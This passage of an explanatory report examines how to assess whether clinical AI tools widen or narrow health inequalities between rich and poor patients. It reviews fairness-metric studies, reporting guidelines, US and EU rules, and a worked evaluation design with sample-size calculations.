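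In a population split equally between those two groups, average healthy life expectancy is 69.1 years, but with an ε of 11 the equally distributed equivalent is 66.6. People with that much aversion to inequality would give up two and a half years of average healthy life to make everyone equal. At the margin, they would value an extra year in the deprived group about 6.6 times as much as one in the other group. If Southside and Northside had these life expectancies, and each death prevented added the same number of years, Tool C would beat Tool A, because it needed a weight of only two to do so.

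The equally distributed equivalent rises whenever anyone's health improves, so levelling down can't raise it. This is its main advantage over the five measures of inequality, all of which ranked Tool B above Tool A. Applied to survivors per 1,000, with the same ε of 11, the equivalent is 988.4 for Tool A and 985.9 for Tool B.

Its main weakness is the aversion parameter, which is estimated from survey answers about hypothetical populations but used to make decisions about real ones. Analysts can show how the ranking changes with different values of the parameter, as in the falls study. They also have to treat all differences between the socio-economic groups as unfair, and they often lack direct evidence of how a programme's benefits are divided between rich and poor.

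Applied studies have found trade-offs between improving total health and reducing inequality. In *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Health Care Programmes*, Asaria, Griffin and colleagues (2015) expected the National Health Service's bowel cancer screening programme to improve average health but widen inequalities by deprivation and ethnicity. They compared ways of reminding people to take part. According to *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns*, targeted reminders added less health in total than reminders for everyone but reduced inequality more.

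Published studies may overstate how often programmes improve equity. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age* (Cookson, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 54 studies, of which 78% found that a programme improved equity and only 6% found that it harmed equity, and suggests publication bias as a possible reason. In his 2024 talk, Cookson presented preliminary results in which concern for inequality usually left the standard verdict on a new medicine unchanged, though in some cases it might justify paying up to 30% more per QALY.

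### Applying the method to AI tools

Economic studies of AI tools often report good value for money. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* reviewed 40 evaluations, of which 21 found the tool saved money and another 17 found it cost-effective. But a tool can be good value overall however its gains are distributed, even if the poorest patients are worse off.

The benefits of AI in cancer screening may be unevenly distributed. Roadevin and Hill (2025) argue in *AI interventions in cancer screening* that current AI tools mostly benefit people who already attend screening, through more accurate readings and shorter waits. People who don't attend have the worst cancer outcomes and gain little.

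Suppose Northside has 100 ill people and Southside has 200, and 90% of those in Northside attend screening but only 40% of those in Southside do. An AI tool that raises the share of attenders' cases found by screening from 80% to 90% would find nine more cases in Northside and eight more in Southside. Raising Southside's attendance from 40% to 50%, without AI, would find 16 more cases there. An analysis that compared the AI tool only with current screening would leave out this alternative.

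The argument does not apply to every tool. AI eye examinations at the Johns Hopkins clinics reached more patients from deprived neighbourhoods. A distributional analysis could start from those results, but it would also need data on how many patients in each group received treatment, how much sight the treatment saved and what care the clinics gave up to pay for the cameras.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues calculated subgroup net benefit for lung cancer screening, which is one part of such an analysis. Adding costs, displaced care and a separate treatment effect for each deprivation fifth would complete it.

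Planners can also build the target into the software that allocates help. *New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes* simulated a digital health programme with limited staff time or other resources, modelling patients' engagement and health together and giving the planning algorithm equity-focused objectives. A simulation can compare targets inexpensively, before a bad one harms patients. Its results are reliable only if its assumptions about how each group responds to help are accurate.

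## What reviews of fairness in medicine have found

Most research on fairness in clinical AI compares how well models perform for different groups of patients. Very little of it follows patients to find out whether they got care or became healthier. The evidence for this comes mainly from scoping reviews, which map what a field has studied but usually don't grade the quality of each study.

### What fairness studies measure

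*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest of these reviews, searched five databases up to September 2024 and included 467 studies. All of them used retrospective data, which can show how a model would have performed but seldom how it affected patients.

Of these studies, 435 (93.1%) used group fairness. Of those, 346 compared a performance measure, such as sensitivity, across groups, and 134 compared the share of patients with a positive prediction. Only 14 checked calibration, although using one decision threshold for everyone is hard to defend unless the model is calibrated in each group.

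Those studies all set out to examine fairness, but fairness checks are much rarer among prediction models in general. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 23 highly cited papers on heart disease models and 22 on COVID-19 models. None of the 45 papers used a fairness metric, though they had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because such metrics were already well known when the pandemic began.

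That zero depends on a narrow definition, because the six metrics that Rountree and colleagues list all apply to yes-or-no decisions. They also found that comparing AUROC between groups was "somewhat common", and Matos and colleagues count equal AUROC as a fairness metric. Some of the 45 papers had therefore done part of a fairness check, but they rarely discussed what the differences meant for patients.

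Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies of machine learning in the care of people with life-limiting illnesses. They judged that 8 studies fully addressed equity in model performance, 8 partially addressed it and 105 did not address it. Reporting performance separately for demographic groups was enough for a study to count as fully addressing equity. Two of the studies graded "partial" had done this, one by age and the other by age, sex and income, so a consistent count would be at least 10 studies, or 8% of the total.

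### How often studies compare rich and poor patients

The most common characteristics in the 467 studies were race or ethnicity (261 studies), sex or gender (241) and age (141). The text of the review ranks socio-economic status fourth without giving a number, so at most 141 studies (30%) examined it. An earlier version of the review, *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), covered 272 studies and also ranked it fourth without a number.

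The choice of data probably explains part of the shortage. Two-thirds of the 467 studies used only public datasets, and 15 of these datasets appeared in five or more studies. Researchers used only four of the 15 to study socio-economic status: a set of Boston hospital records, a related collection of chest X-rays, a US survey of medical spending and a US cancer registry. They used none of the popular collections of skin or eye images for this purpose.

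Reviews of narrower fields counted very few studies that examined socio-economic differences or bias. In palliative care, 3 of the 121 studies compared a model's performance by socio-economic position. One used the area deprivation index, one income, and one both homelessness and neighbourhood socio-economic status. *Machine Learning Used in Communicable Disease Control* found that 4 of 209 studies considered socio-economic bias.

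Researchers who have socio-economic data don't always use it to test fairness. *Machine learning used to study risk factors for chronic diseases* reports that studies with a wide range of sociodemographic variables included them mainly to improve model performance. Even *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review about low-income patients, relies partly on racial comparisons to discuss fairness. One study it cites found that a method for identifying patients' social circumstances from health records worked poorly for non-White and Hispanic patients. Another found no meaningful difference between racial and ethnic groups in a model of social risk.

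Matos and colleagues describe one of the few socio-economic results, from models that predicted death and readmission among intensive-care patients. The models had higher false positive rates for patients from communities with lower incomes or less education. However, the researchers used a 50% decision threshold only for demonstration, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise at a threshold a hospital might choose.

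### Choosing among 63 metrics

Matos and colleagues searched for papers published between 2014 and October 2024 and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 of them. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility, meaning whether a model leads to better decisions. Twenty of the papers came from AI research, 14 from biomedicine and 8 from applied ethics.

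To help evaluators choose, Matos and colleagues provide a decision tree with three questions:

1. Are the patterns in the recorded outcomes acceptable as a reference? If they are, the evaluator compares the model's performance between groups. If not, the evaluator uses a metric that ignores the outcomes.
2. Does the evaluator want to assess the estimated probabilities, or the yes-or-no classifications that result from applying a threshold?
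3. If the metric uses outcomes, which kind of performance matters? For probabilities, the choices are discrimination (how well the model ranks patients), calibration and overall performance. For classifications, they are a single aspect such as sensitivity, a summary such as accuracy, and clinical utility.

They also grade the metrics. The table shows their advice on the best-known ones.

| Metric | Grade | Condition or reason |
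|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended, with a condition | The factor that justifies different rates should not interact with group membership |
| Equal AUROC | Recommended, with a condition | Report a calibration metric as well |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended, with a condition | There must be a clear clinical reason for using it |
| Demographic parity | Use with caution | Suitable only if the groups have the same risk |
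| Calibration within groups | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a measure of discrimination |
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | Report false positive rates as well |
| Predictive parity | Use with caution | Report negative predictive values as well |
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | It is unclear how to combine its two error rates |
| Equal accuracy | Inadvisable | It treats every kind of error as equally bad |

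This advice conflicts with common practice. Liu and colleagues list equal opportunity, equalised odds and demographic parity as typical metrics in the studies they reviewed, and none of the three is in the recommended group. But the grades are expert judgements, which Matos and colleagues say researchers still need to test with simulations or real data. One of their tables lists subgroup net benefit among the metrics that do not use outcomes. That must be a mistake, because calculating net benefit requires knowing which patients had the disease.

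The first question in the tree can lead an evaluator to the wrong metric. Matos and colleagues suggest that a metric that ignores outcomes might have revealed the bias in the US care management score earlier. But the score would have appeared to favor Black patients under demographic parity, the simplest such metric, because it selected them more often than White patients. A hospital that enforced parity would have given Black patients fewer places, even though they were sicker than White patients with the same scores.

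An evaluator using conditional statistical parity would have found the problem by comparing patients with the same number of chronic conditions. But that comparison requires a sound measure of illness, so an evaluator who rejects the recorded outcomes must still find another way to measure need.

### How reviews classify access and outcomes

The reviews tend to define equity more broadly than they measure it. Liu and colleagues illustrate health equity with two people who are born with different health needs but end up equally healthy. This example judges equity by health outcomes, but most of the studies they counted compared model performance.

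In an older survey, *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Feng, Du and colleagues divide fairness problems into two kinds, neither of which concerns patients' outcomes. Equal allocation concerns how a model shares out resources such as vaccines or transplants, and equal performance concerns whether its predictions are equally accurate across groups. They recommend equal allocation when groups should receive proportionate shares or when past discrimination has distorted the labels, and equal performance when accuracy is crucial, as in a system that alerts staff to deteriorating patients.

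These match two of the three aims that Rajkomar and colleagues set out in 2018. The third, equal outcomes, which they considered most important, has no category in the later survey. The survey also wrongly treats equal opportunity as another name for equal positive predictive value, so a reader who relied on it could check one and report it as the other.

Category labels can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues counted 18 studies of "distribution fairness", which they define as the fair distribution of limited resources. Most of these studies were about computing rather than access to care. Some were about how hospitals that train a model together should share its benefits, such as whether each should get an equally accurate model or a reward that reflects the data it contributed.

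In their palliative care review, Zaidi and colleagues graded studies of access lower than studies of accuracy. One study found racial disparities in hospice use across 362 hospitals, and another examined differences between demographic groups in the timing of palliative care consultations. Both were graded "partial" because neither reported a model's performance by group. A study that reported only AUROC by race and language received the full grade. This ranking suits a review of models but not an assessment of health equity. According to the review, about 75% of people nearing the end of life could benefit from palliative care, but only a minority of those eligible receive it.

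*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026) uses a more helpful classification. It separates algorithmic fairness (whether a model performs comparably across groups) from procedural equity (whether training, consent and oversight are fair) and distributive equity (which departments and populations have the tool). Of the 23 studies reviewed, 18 addressed at least one of the three, most often algorithmic fairness.

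Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Advancing Health Equity through Multi-Level Fairness in Health Informatics*, argue that fairness metrics are not enough and that evaluators should also track whether predictions lead to equitable follow-up care, resource allocation and outcomes. They propose multi-level fairness, which combines corrections at two or more stages (in the data, during training and in the model's outputs). In a review they cite, 70 of 341 studies of bias mitigation combined techniques.

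Souligne and Subbian's argument about metrics is stronger than their case for the remedy. They rank models from Level 0, with no correction, to Level 3, with several corrections and transparent reporting, and illustrate equity improving at each level. But the levels are based on what developers did and don't measure what happened to patients. Their main medical example, a model of risks after liver transplants, made predictions more equitable across age, gender and racial groups, which improved their quality. They acknowledge that many studies of multi-level fairness don't adequately analyse whether patients benefited.

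### What the searches missed

For their review, Matos and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to fairness, metrics, medicine and models. They left out "bias", "parity" and "disparity" because different disciplines use these words in different ways. This kept the search manageable, but researchers who study unequal care usually call their subject "disparities". The search could therefore easily miss a paper that compared a model's effects on rich and poor patients without mentioning fairness.

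The database search found 19 of the 42 papers, and following up references found the other 23. Some of those 23 may have come from outside medicine, so a search for clinical papers would have missed them.

A review can also include more studies because its inclusion rules changed, even if the field didn't grow. The 2024 version of Liu and colleagues' review included 272 studies, and the 2025 version included 467 after searching only nine more months of publications. The 2024 version required a clear definition or quantification of fairness, while the 2025 version accepted papers with a clear description of bias or fairness. Liu and colleagues also acknowledged in the 2024 version that ambiguous terms such as "bias" and "fair" may have caused them to miss studies. The 72% increase is therefore not a reliable measure of how much research on fairness grew in those nine months.

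Broader search terms would not fully correct the emphasis on models. In *Strategies to Improve the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Equity*, Berdahl, Baker and colleagues (2023) included "disparities", "income" and "socioeconomic status" among their search terms, and covered news articles and regulators' documents as well as research. They identified 18 equity issues and 15 strategies in 660 documents. One issue was that health services may deploy AI more often in high-income areas, but the most common issues concerned data and model design.

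Berdahl and colleagues also interviewed nine people from across health care, including a patient advocate, clinicians and an insurer. Four of them wanted research on outcomes such as cost, quality and access for vulnerable groups, but thought developers might find these outcomes hard to measure. That difficulty may explain more of the gap than the search terms do.

The review by Efird and colleagues, which found that only 22 of 166 articles defined health equity, is limited in a different way because it searched only for reviews, commentaries, editorials and opinion pieces. About 64% of its articles were of the last three kinds, but that share reflects the search rather than the field. For the same reason, the low number of definitions shows how people write about AI and equity, not how researchers evaluate models. Efird and colleagues also could not tell whether following the articles' advice,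 such as keeping humans involved in decisions and training models on representative data, reduces inequity.

Their sample is also mostly American. Of the 166 articles, 116 (70%) had a first author working in the United States, one had a first author working in Africa, and none had a first author working in South America. US studies also made up 55% of the palliative care review. This matters because some common US measures of socio-economic position, such as Medicaid coverage, have no direct equivalent in many other countries. Efird and colleagues question whether practices that reduce inequity in the United States would have the same effect in poorer countries.

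### Which parts of the chain the reviews cover

The table shows what each review can contribute on the four parts of the chain from need to outcome.

| Review | Need | Access | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efird and colleagues | No | Advice only | Advice only | No |
| Matos and colleagues | Only as a condition in some metrics | No | Yes | One metric, which estimates benefit |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Very little | Yes | No |
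| Feng and colleagues | No | Only how a model allocates resources | Yes | No |
| Rountree and colleagues | No | No | Yes, mainly missing checks | No |
| Zaidi and colleagues | No | A few studies of use and timing | Yes | Not compared between groups |
| Souligne and Subbian | No | Argument only | Yes | Argument only |
| Berdahl and colleagues | No | Issues and advice | Issues and advice | No |
| *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation* | No | Who has the tool | Yes | No |

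Of need, access, quality and outcomes, quality is the only one that most reviews cover with evidence. None of the reviews measures need independently of health records, so none can show whether the models in its studies direct care to the people who need it most. Subgroup net benefit comes closest to measuring outcomes, but it relies on an assumed treatment effect rather than on observations of patients' health.

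Relevant evidence also exists outside this literature. The Johns Hopkins study of AI eye screening compared testing rates by neighbourhood deprivation, but it would not qualify for the review by Matos and colleagues because it did not propose or define a fairness metric. A search for evidence about poor patients' access to care therefore also needs to include studies of screening, referral and treatment rates, including those that do not mention fairness.

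## From stated principles to an evaluation that can be carried out

Hospitals, developers and researchers can choose from several published guidelines on fairness in clinical AI. To act on one, an evaluator needs to know what quantity to measure, which groups to compare, how large a difference is acceptable, and what happens if the difference is larger. Most guidelines specify the comparison but leave the threshold to the user.

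### Guidelines for researchers and developers

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. Several concern equity. Researchers should describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups, say whether they assessed the outcome consistently across those groups, and report performance for key subgroups with confidence intervals. They should also explain why they chose the outcome, so a team that trained a model to predict cost would have to justify that choice.

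The TRIPOD+AI checklist covers only reporting, and Collins and colleagues say that it does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. Researchers have to describe any approaches they used to address fairness, so a team that used none can comply by saying so. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a system for scoring how completely papers follow the checklist, but a high score would not show that a model is fair.

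*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the studies themselves. An assessor answers 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, then rates the concern about quality or the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. One question is whether researchers assessed the outcome similarly for all participants. If doctors test Southside patients less often than equally ill Northside patients, the answer is no, although a single "no" does not automatically mean a high-risk rating.

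The US care management score trained on cost could do well on that question, because insurers record everyone's costs in much the same way. An assessor could still find the problem under "applicability", which covers whether the predicted outcome matches the intended use, but only after writing down that the model is meant to find people in need. Moons and colleagues add that the ultimate assessment of fairness comes when a health service uses the model in daily practice.

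The STANDING Together recommendations are more specific about comparisons. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the recommendations, which more than 350 people from 58 countries helped develop. Developers should identify in advance the groups at risk of worse performance or harm, then compare each group with the others and with the whole study population. They should also look for gaps in groups they had not expected to be at risk. People who compile datasets should point out labels that are likely to be biased, such as cost used as a proxy for need.

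If performance differs, developers should report the clinical implications as risks and document how they will monitor and reduce them. But developers, evaluators and auditors decide for themselves whether a difference is large enough to investigate. Regulators told Alderman and colleagues that they found it hard to know how high to set the standard.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), a preprint guideline from 117 experts in 50 countries, suggests metrics including true positive rates, statistical parity and equalised odds. It gives no rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

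A developer could also follow most of the guideline without comparing rich and poor patients. Evaluating bias is "highly recommended" for tools meant for clinical use, but only where data on patients' characteristics are available, and collecting those data is merely "recommended". The guideline lists socio-economic status as a possible source of bias, but not among its examples of data to collect.

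Such guidelines are vague partly because of how experts write them. Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) report in the published version of *FUTURE-AI* that they discarded recommendations that drew considerable negative feedback, particularly those that suggested specific methods. There is also good reason to avoid a universal threshold, since a 5-point gap in sensitivity matters more for a cancer test than for an appointment reminder, but somebody still has to set a threshold for each model.

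### HEAAL, a procedure for hospitals

Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL) gives that job to the hospital. Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, describe 37 procedures for assessing an existing tool and 34 for a new one. The procedures cover five domains:

- accountability: who is responsible for the tool and how they monitor it;
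- fairness: whether it performs equitably for advantaged and disadvantaged groups;
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the problem, including whether a simpler rule would do;
- reliability and validity: whether its results are consistent and accurate;
- transparency: whether the hospital explains the tool's limits and risks to staff and patients.

The hospital first measures existing inequities in its own data and identifies the disadvantaged groups. It then sets equity objectives, chooses fairness metrics and records its reasons. After testing and introducing the AI tool, it monitors the gaps between groups. If the results diverge from the objectives, it updates or withdraws the tool, which is an unusually clear consequence. However, an objective can be as modest as keeping inequity at its current level, so a hospital could follow every step without reducing inequity.

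The evidence for HEAAL concerns whether staff can use it. Data scientists at Duke Health, a US hospital system, applied the first version to their own model for predicting sepsis in children and found that it made them repeat similar analyses. A project manager and two data scientists then tried a reorganised version on the same model, and the project manager found it demanding but manageable. Neither test measured whether patients were better off, and Kim and colleagues had not yet tried HEAAL on a tool bought from an outside company, though hospitals get most of their AI that way.

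HEAAL also separates a model's fairness on past data from its effect on health equity. Suppose a model flags 100 Southside patients for kidney disease, of whom 50 have a diagnosis and another 30 have the disease but no diagnosis. Its positive predictive value is 50% when calculated from the records, but the true figure is 80%. The model looks poor because doctors missed cases, and using it to offer tests could reduce the inequity. Records can also be distorted by overdiagnosis, as in Kim and colleagues' example of child neglect, which clinicians may record too readily in disadvantaged families. A hospital could use a model that predicts neglect to offer families support, aiming to reduce cases in every group.

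| Instrument | Quantity | Comparison | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers choose | Key subgroups | None | None |
| PROBAST+AI | Calibration, discrimination and net benefit, as examples | Whether methods were similar for all participants | Assessor's judgement | A rating |
| STANDING Together | Developers choose | Each group with the others and with the whole population | Left to users | A plan to reduce the risk |
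| FUTURE-AI | Several metrics, with no rule for choosing | Between groups | None | Try corrections and report remaining bias |
| HEAAL | Hospital chooses | Advantaged and disadvantaged groups, over time | Hospital sets objectives | Update or withdraw the tool |

HEAAL is therefore the best starting point for a hospital, but it does not settle what to measure. Before developing it, the team interviewed 89 people, including 13 experts on AI ethics and bias, and could not reach consensus on how best to assess a tool's effect on health inequities.

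### Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

The law does not set the missing thresholds. In the United States, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health organisations that receive federal funding from discriminating through decision-support tools. Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. The list does not include income, so if a model works badly for poor patients, the rule probably helps them only if the harm also amounts to discrimination on one of the six listed grounds.

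A separate federal transparency rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified health record software, from January 2025, to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they had tested the tools for fairness. It set no minimum result for those tests. In December 2025, the US health department proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements. A hospital that wants the information should therefore require it in its contract with the developer.

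In August 2025, Medicare also removed three of its equity measures from its hospital quality reporting programme. For one, hospitals attested to their commitment to health equity. For the other two, they reported how many patients they screened for social needs, such as housing and food, and how many had such needs. None of the three showed whether poor patients received worse care, but the screening could have produced data to check this.

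The European Union's AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale. Developers of these devices must examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to unlawful discrimination and, where appropriate, state in the instructions how the system performs for specific groups. The Act does not set a maximum acceptable difference in performance between groups.

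These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes public authorities' use of AI to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care. Public bodies must assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before using them. This list might cover a model that allocates places on a care programme, even if the model is not a medical device.

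### What hospitals and manufacturers do in practice

Many hospitals check their models for accuracy but not for bias. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. A federal brief on the 2024 survey puts the share checking for bias at about three-quarters, though differences in how the two analyses counted answers may explain part of the rise.

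A hospital could report checking for bias after comparing only men and women, so the share that compares rich and poor patients is probably much smaller. Hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to evaluate their models locally, so checks may be least common in the hospitals that poor patients rely on.

Manufacturers publish even less. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined public documents for 692 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. The documents reported patients' race or ethnicity for only 3.6% of the devices and gave no socio-economic data for 99.1%. Manufacturers may have given the regulator more information than it published, but hospitals can't consider unpublished information when choosing a device.

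### A specification for one model

Suppose a health service covers 50,000 adults and runs a programme that gives patients a named nurse and extra appointments. About 7,500 people need the programme, including 20% of the poorest income fifth and 10% of the richest, but there are only 3,750 places. A model ranks all the adults by risk, and the service offers places to those ranked highest. The table sets out an evaluation. Its last column is partly a judgement, based on the reviews of fairness research and the hospital survey.

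| Step | Specification | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Two or more long-term conditions that the programme can treat and that an examination shows are poorly controlled | Rare; most evaluations use recorded diagnoses or costs |
| Allowable differences | Severity and, if it affects need, age; results with and without refusals; no adjustment for income, insurance, missed appointments or past spending | Rarely stated in advance |
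| Socio-economic measure | Household income in fifths, from a questionnaire; an area index as a second measure | Rare; insurance or an area index is more usual |
| Label check | Scores compared with examined need in a random sample that includes people who never visit a clinic | Very rare |
| Performance | Sensitivity, calibration and net benefit in each group, with intervals | Sensitivity is common in fairness studies; the other two are rare |
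| Access | Share of people in need whom the model selects, staff reach, and the programme enrols and keeps for six months | Rare |
| Outcome | Blood pressure and unplanned admissions after a year, compared with similar patients who had no place | Rare |
| Decision rule | Thresholds, actions and a named person responsible, published before the results | Rare |

This definition is a compromise between defining need as illness and defining it as capacity to benefit. It counts illness, but only from conditions that the programme can treat.

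The label check can also suggest why a gap exists. If people in the poorest fifth are sicker than people in the richest fifth with the same scores, the developer should look for a better label. If people with the same scores are equally ill but the model still selects a smaller share of the poor people in need than of the rich people in need, it is probably worse at identifying illness among the poor. Better information about those patients would help more than a new label.

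### How many people to examine

The main result is the share of people in need whom the model selects in the poorest and richest fifths. The number required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

People in need per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares selected in the two groups. Most people in the sample will not be in need, so researchers have to examine far more people than the formula gives.

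| Shares selected (richest, poorest) | People in need, per group | Examined in the poorest fifth | Examined in the richest fifth | Total examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 25% | 150 | 750 | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| 40% and 30% | 354 | 1,770 | 3,540 | 5,310 |

If half of those invited agree to take part, the health service has to invite 4,500 people for the smaller study and 10,620 for the larger one.

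The smaller study can show that a model is unfair, but it is too imprecise to give much assurance that a model is acceptable. Even if the model selected exactly 40% of people in need in both groups, the interval for the gap would run from about −11 to +11 percentage points, compared with about −7 to +7 in the larger study. A health service that can afford only the smaller study should not pass a model just because the study finds no significant gap.

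To measure outcomes, the service could allocate some of its places by lottery among patients whose scores are close to the cut-off, then follow those who get a place and those who don't. Detecting a fall of 5 mmHg in systolic blood pressure (standard deviation 18 mmHg) within the poorest fifth would require about 200 patients with a place and 200 without. Detecting a fall in unplanned admissions from 30% to 25% would require about 1,250 in each group. That total of 2,500 is more than the 2,000 people in need in the poorest fifth, so several health services would have to combine their data.

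### When to change or stop the model

The health service and its patients have to choose the threshold. With a gap of 10 percentage points, about 200 people in need in the poorest fifth would miss a place they would have had if the model selected them at the same rate as the richest fifth. Under the rule below, that is unacceptable.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The poorest fifth's selection rate is at least 10 points lower, and the interval excludes zero | Do not launch; change the label or inputs, or reserve places, and test again |
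| Any other result whose interval includes a shortfall of 10 points or more | Examine more people; meanwhile, use the model only with places reserved for the poorest fifth |
| The whole interval is below a 10-point shortfall | Launch |
| The model passes, but selected patients in the poorest fifth are at least 10 points less likely to enrol | Keep the model and change the programme, for example with evening visits or transport |
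| After a year, patients with a place in any fifth are doing clearly worse than similar patients without one | Stop offering new places until clinicians find the cause |

If the service plans to examine more people after an unclear result, it should say so at the start and adjust the significance level, because repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. It should also reject any change that narrows the gap by making results worse for the better-served group.

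A hospital could still choose a convenient group of patients or publish only favourable analyses. Kim and colleagues suggest independent registries for assessments of AI tools, similar to those for clinical trials. If the hospital registered its definition of need, the differences it would allow and its decision rule before the first examination, outsiders could check whether it had followed them.
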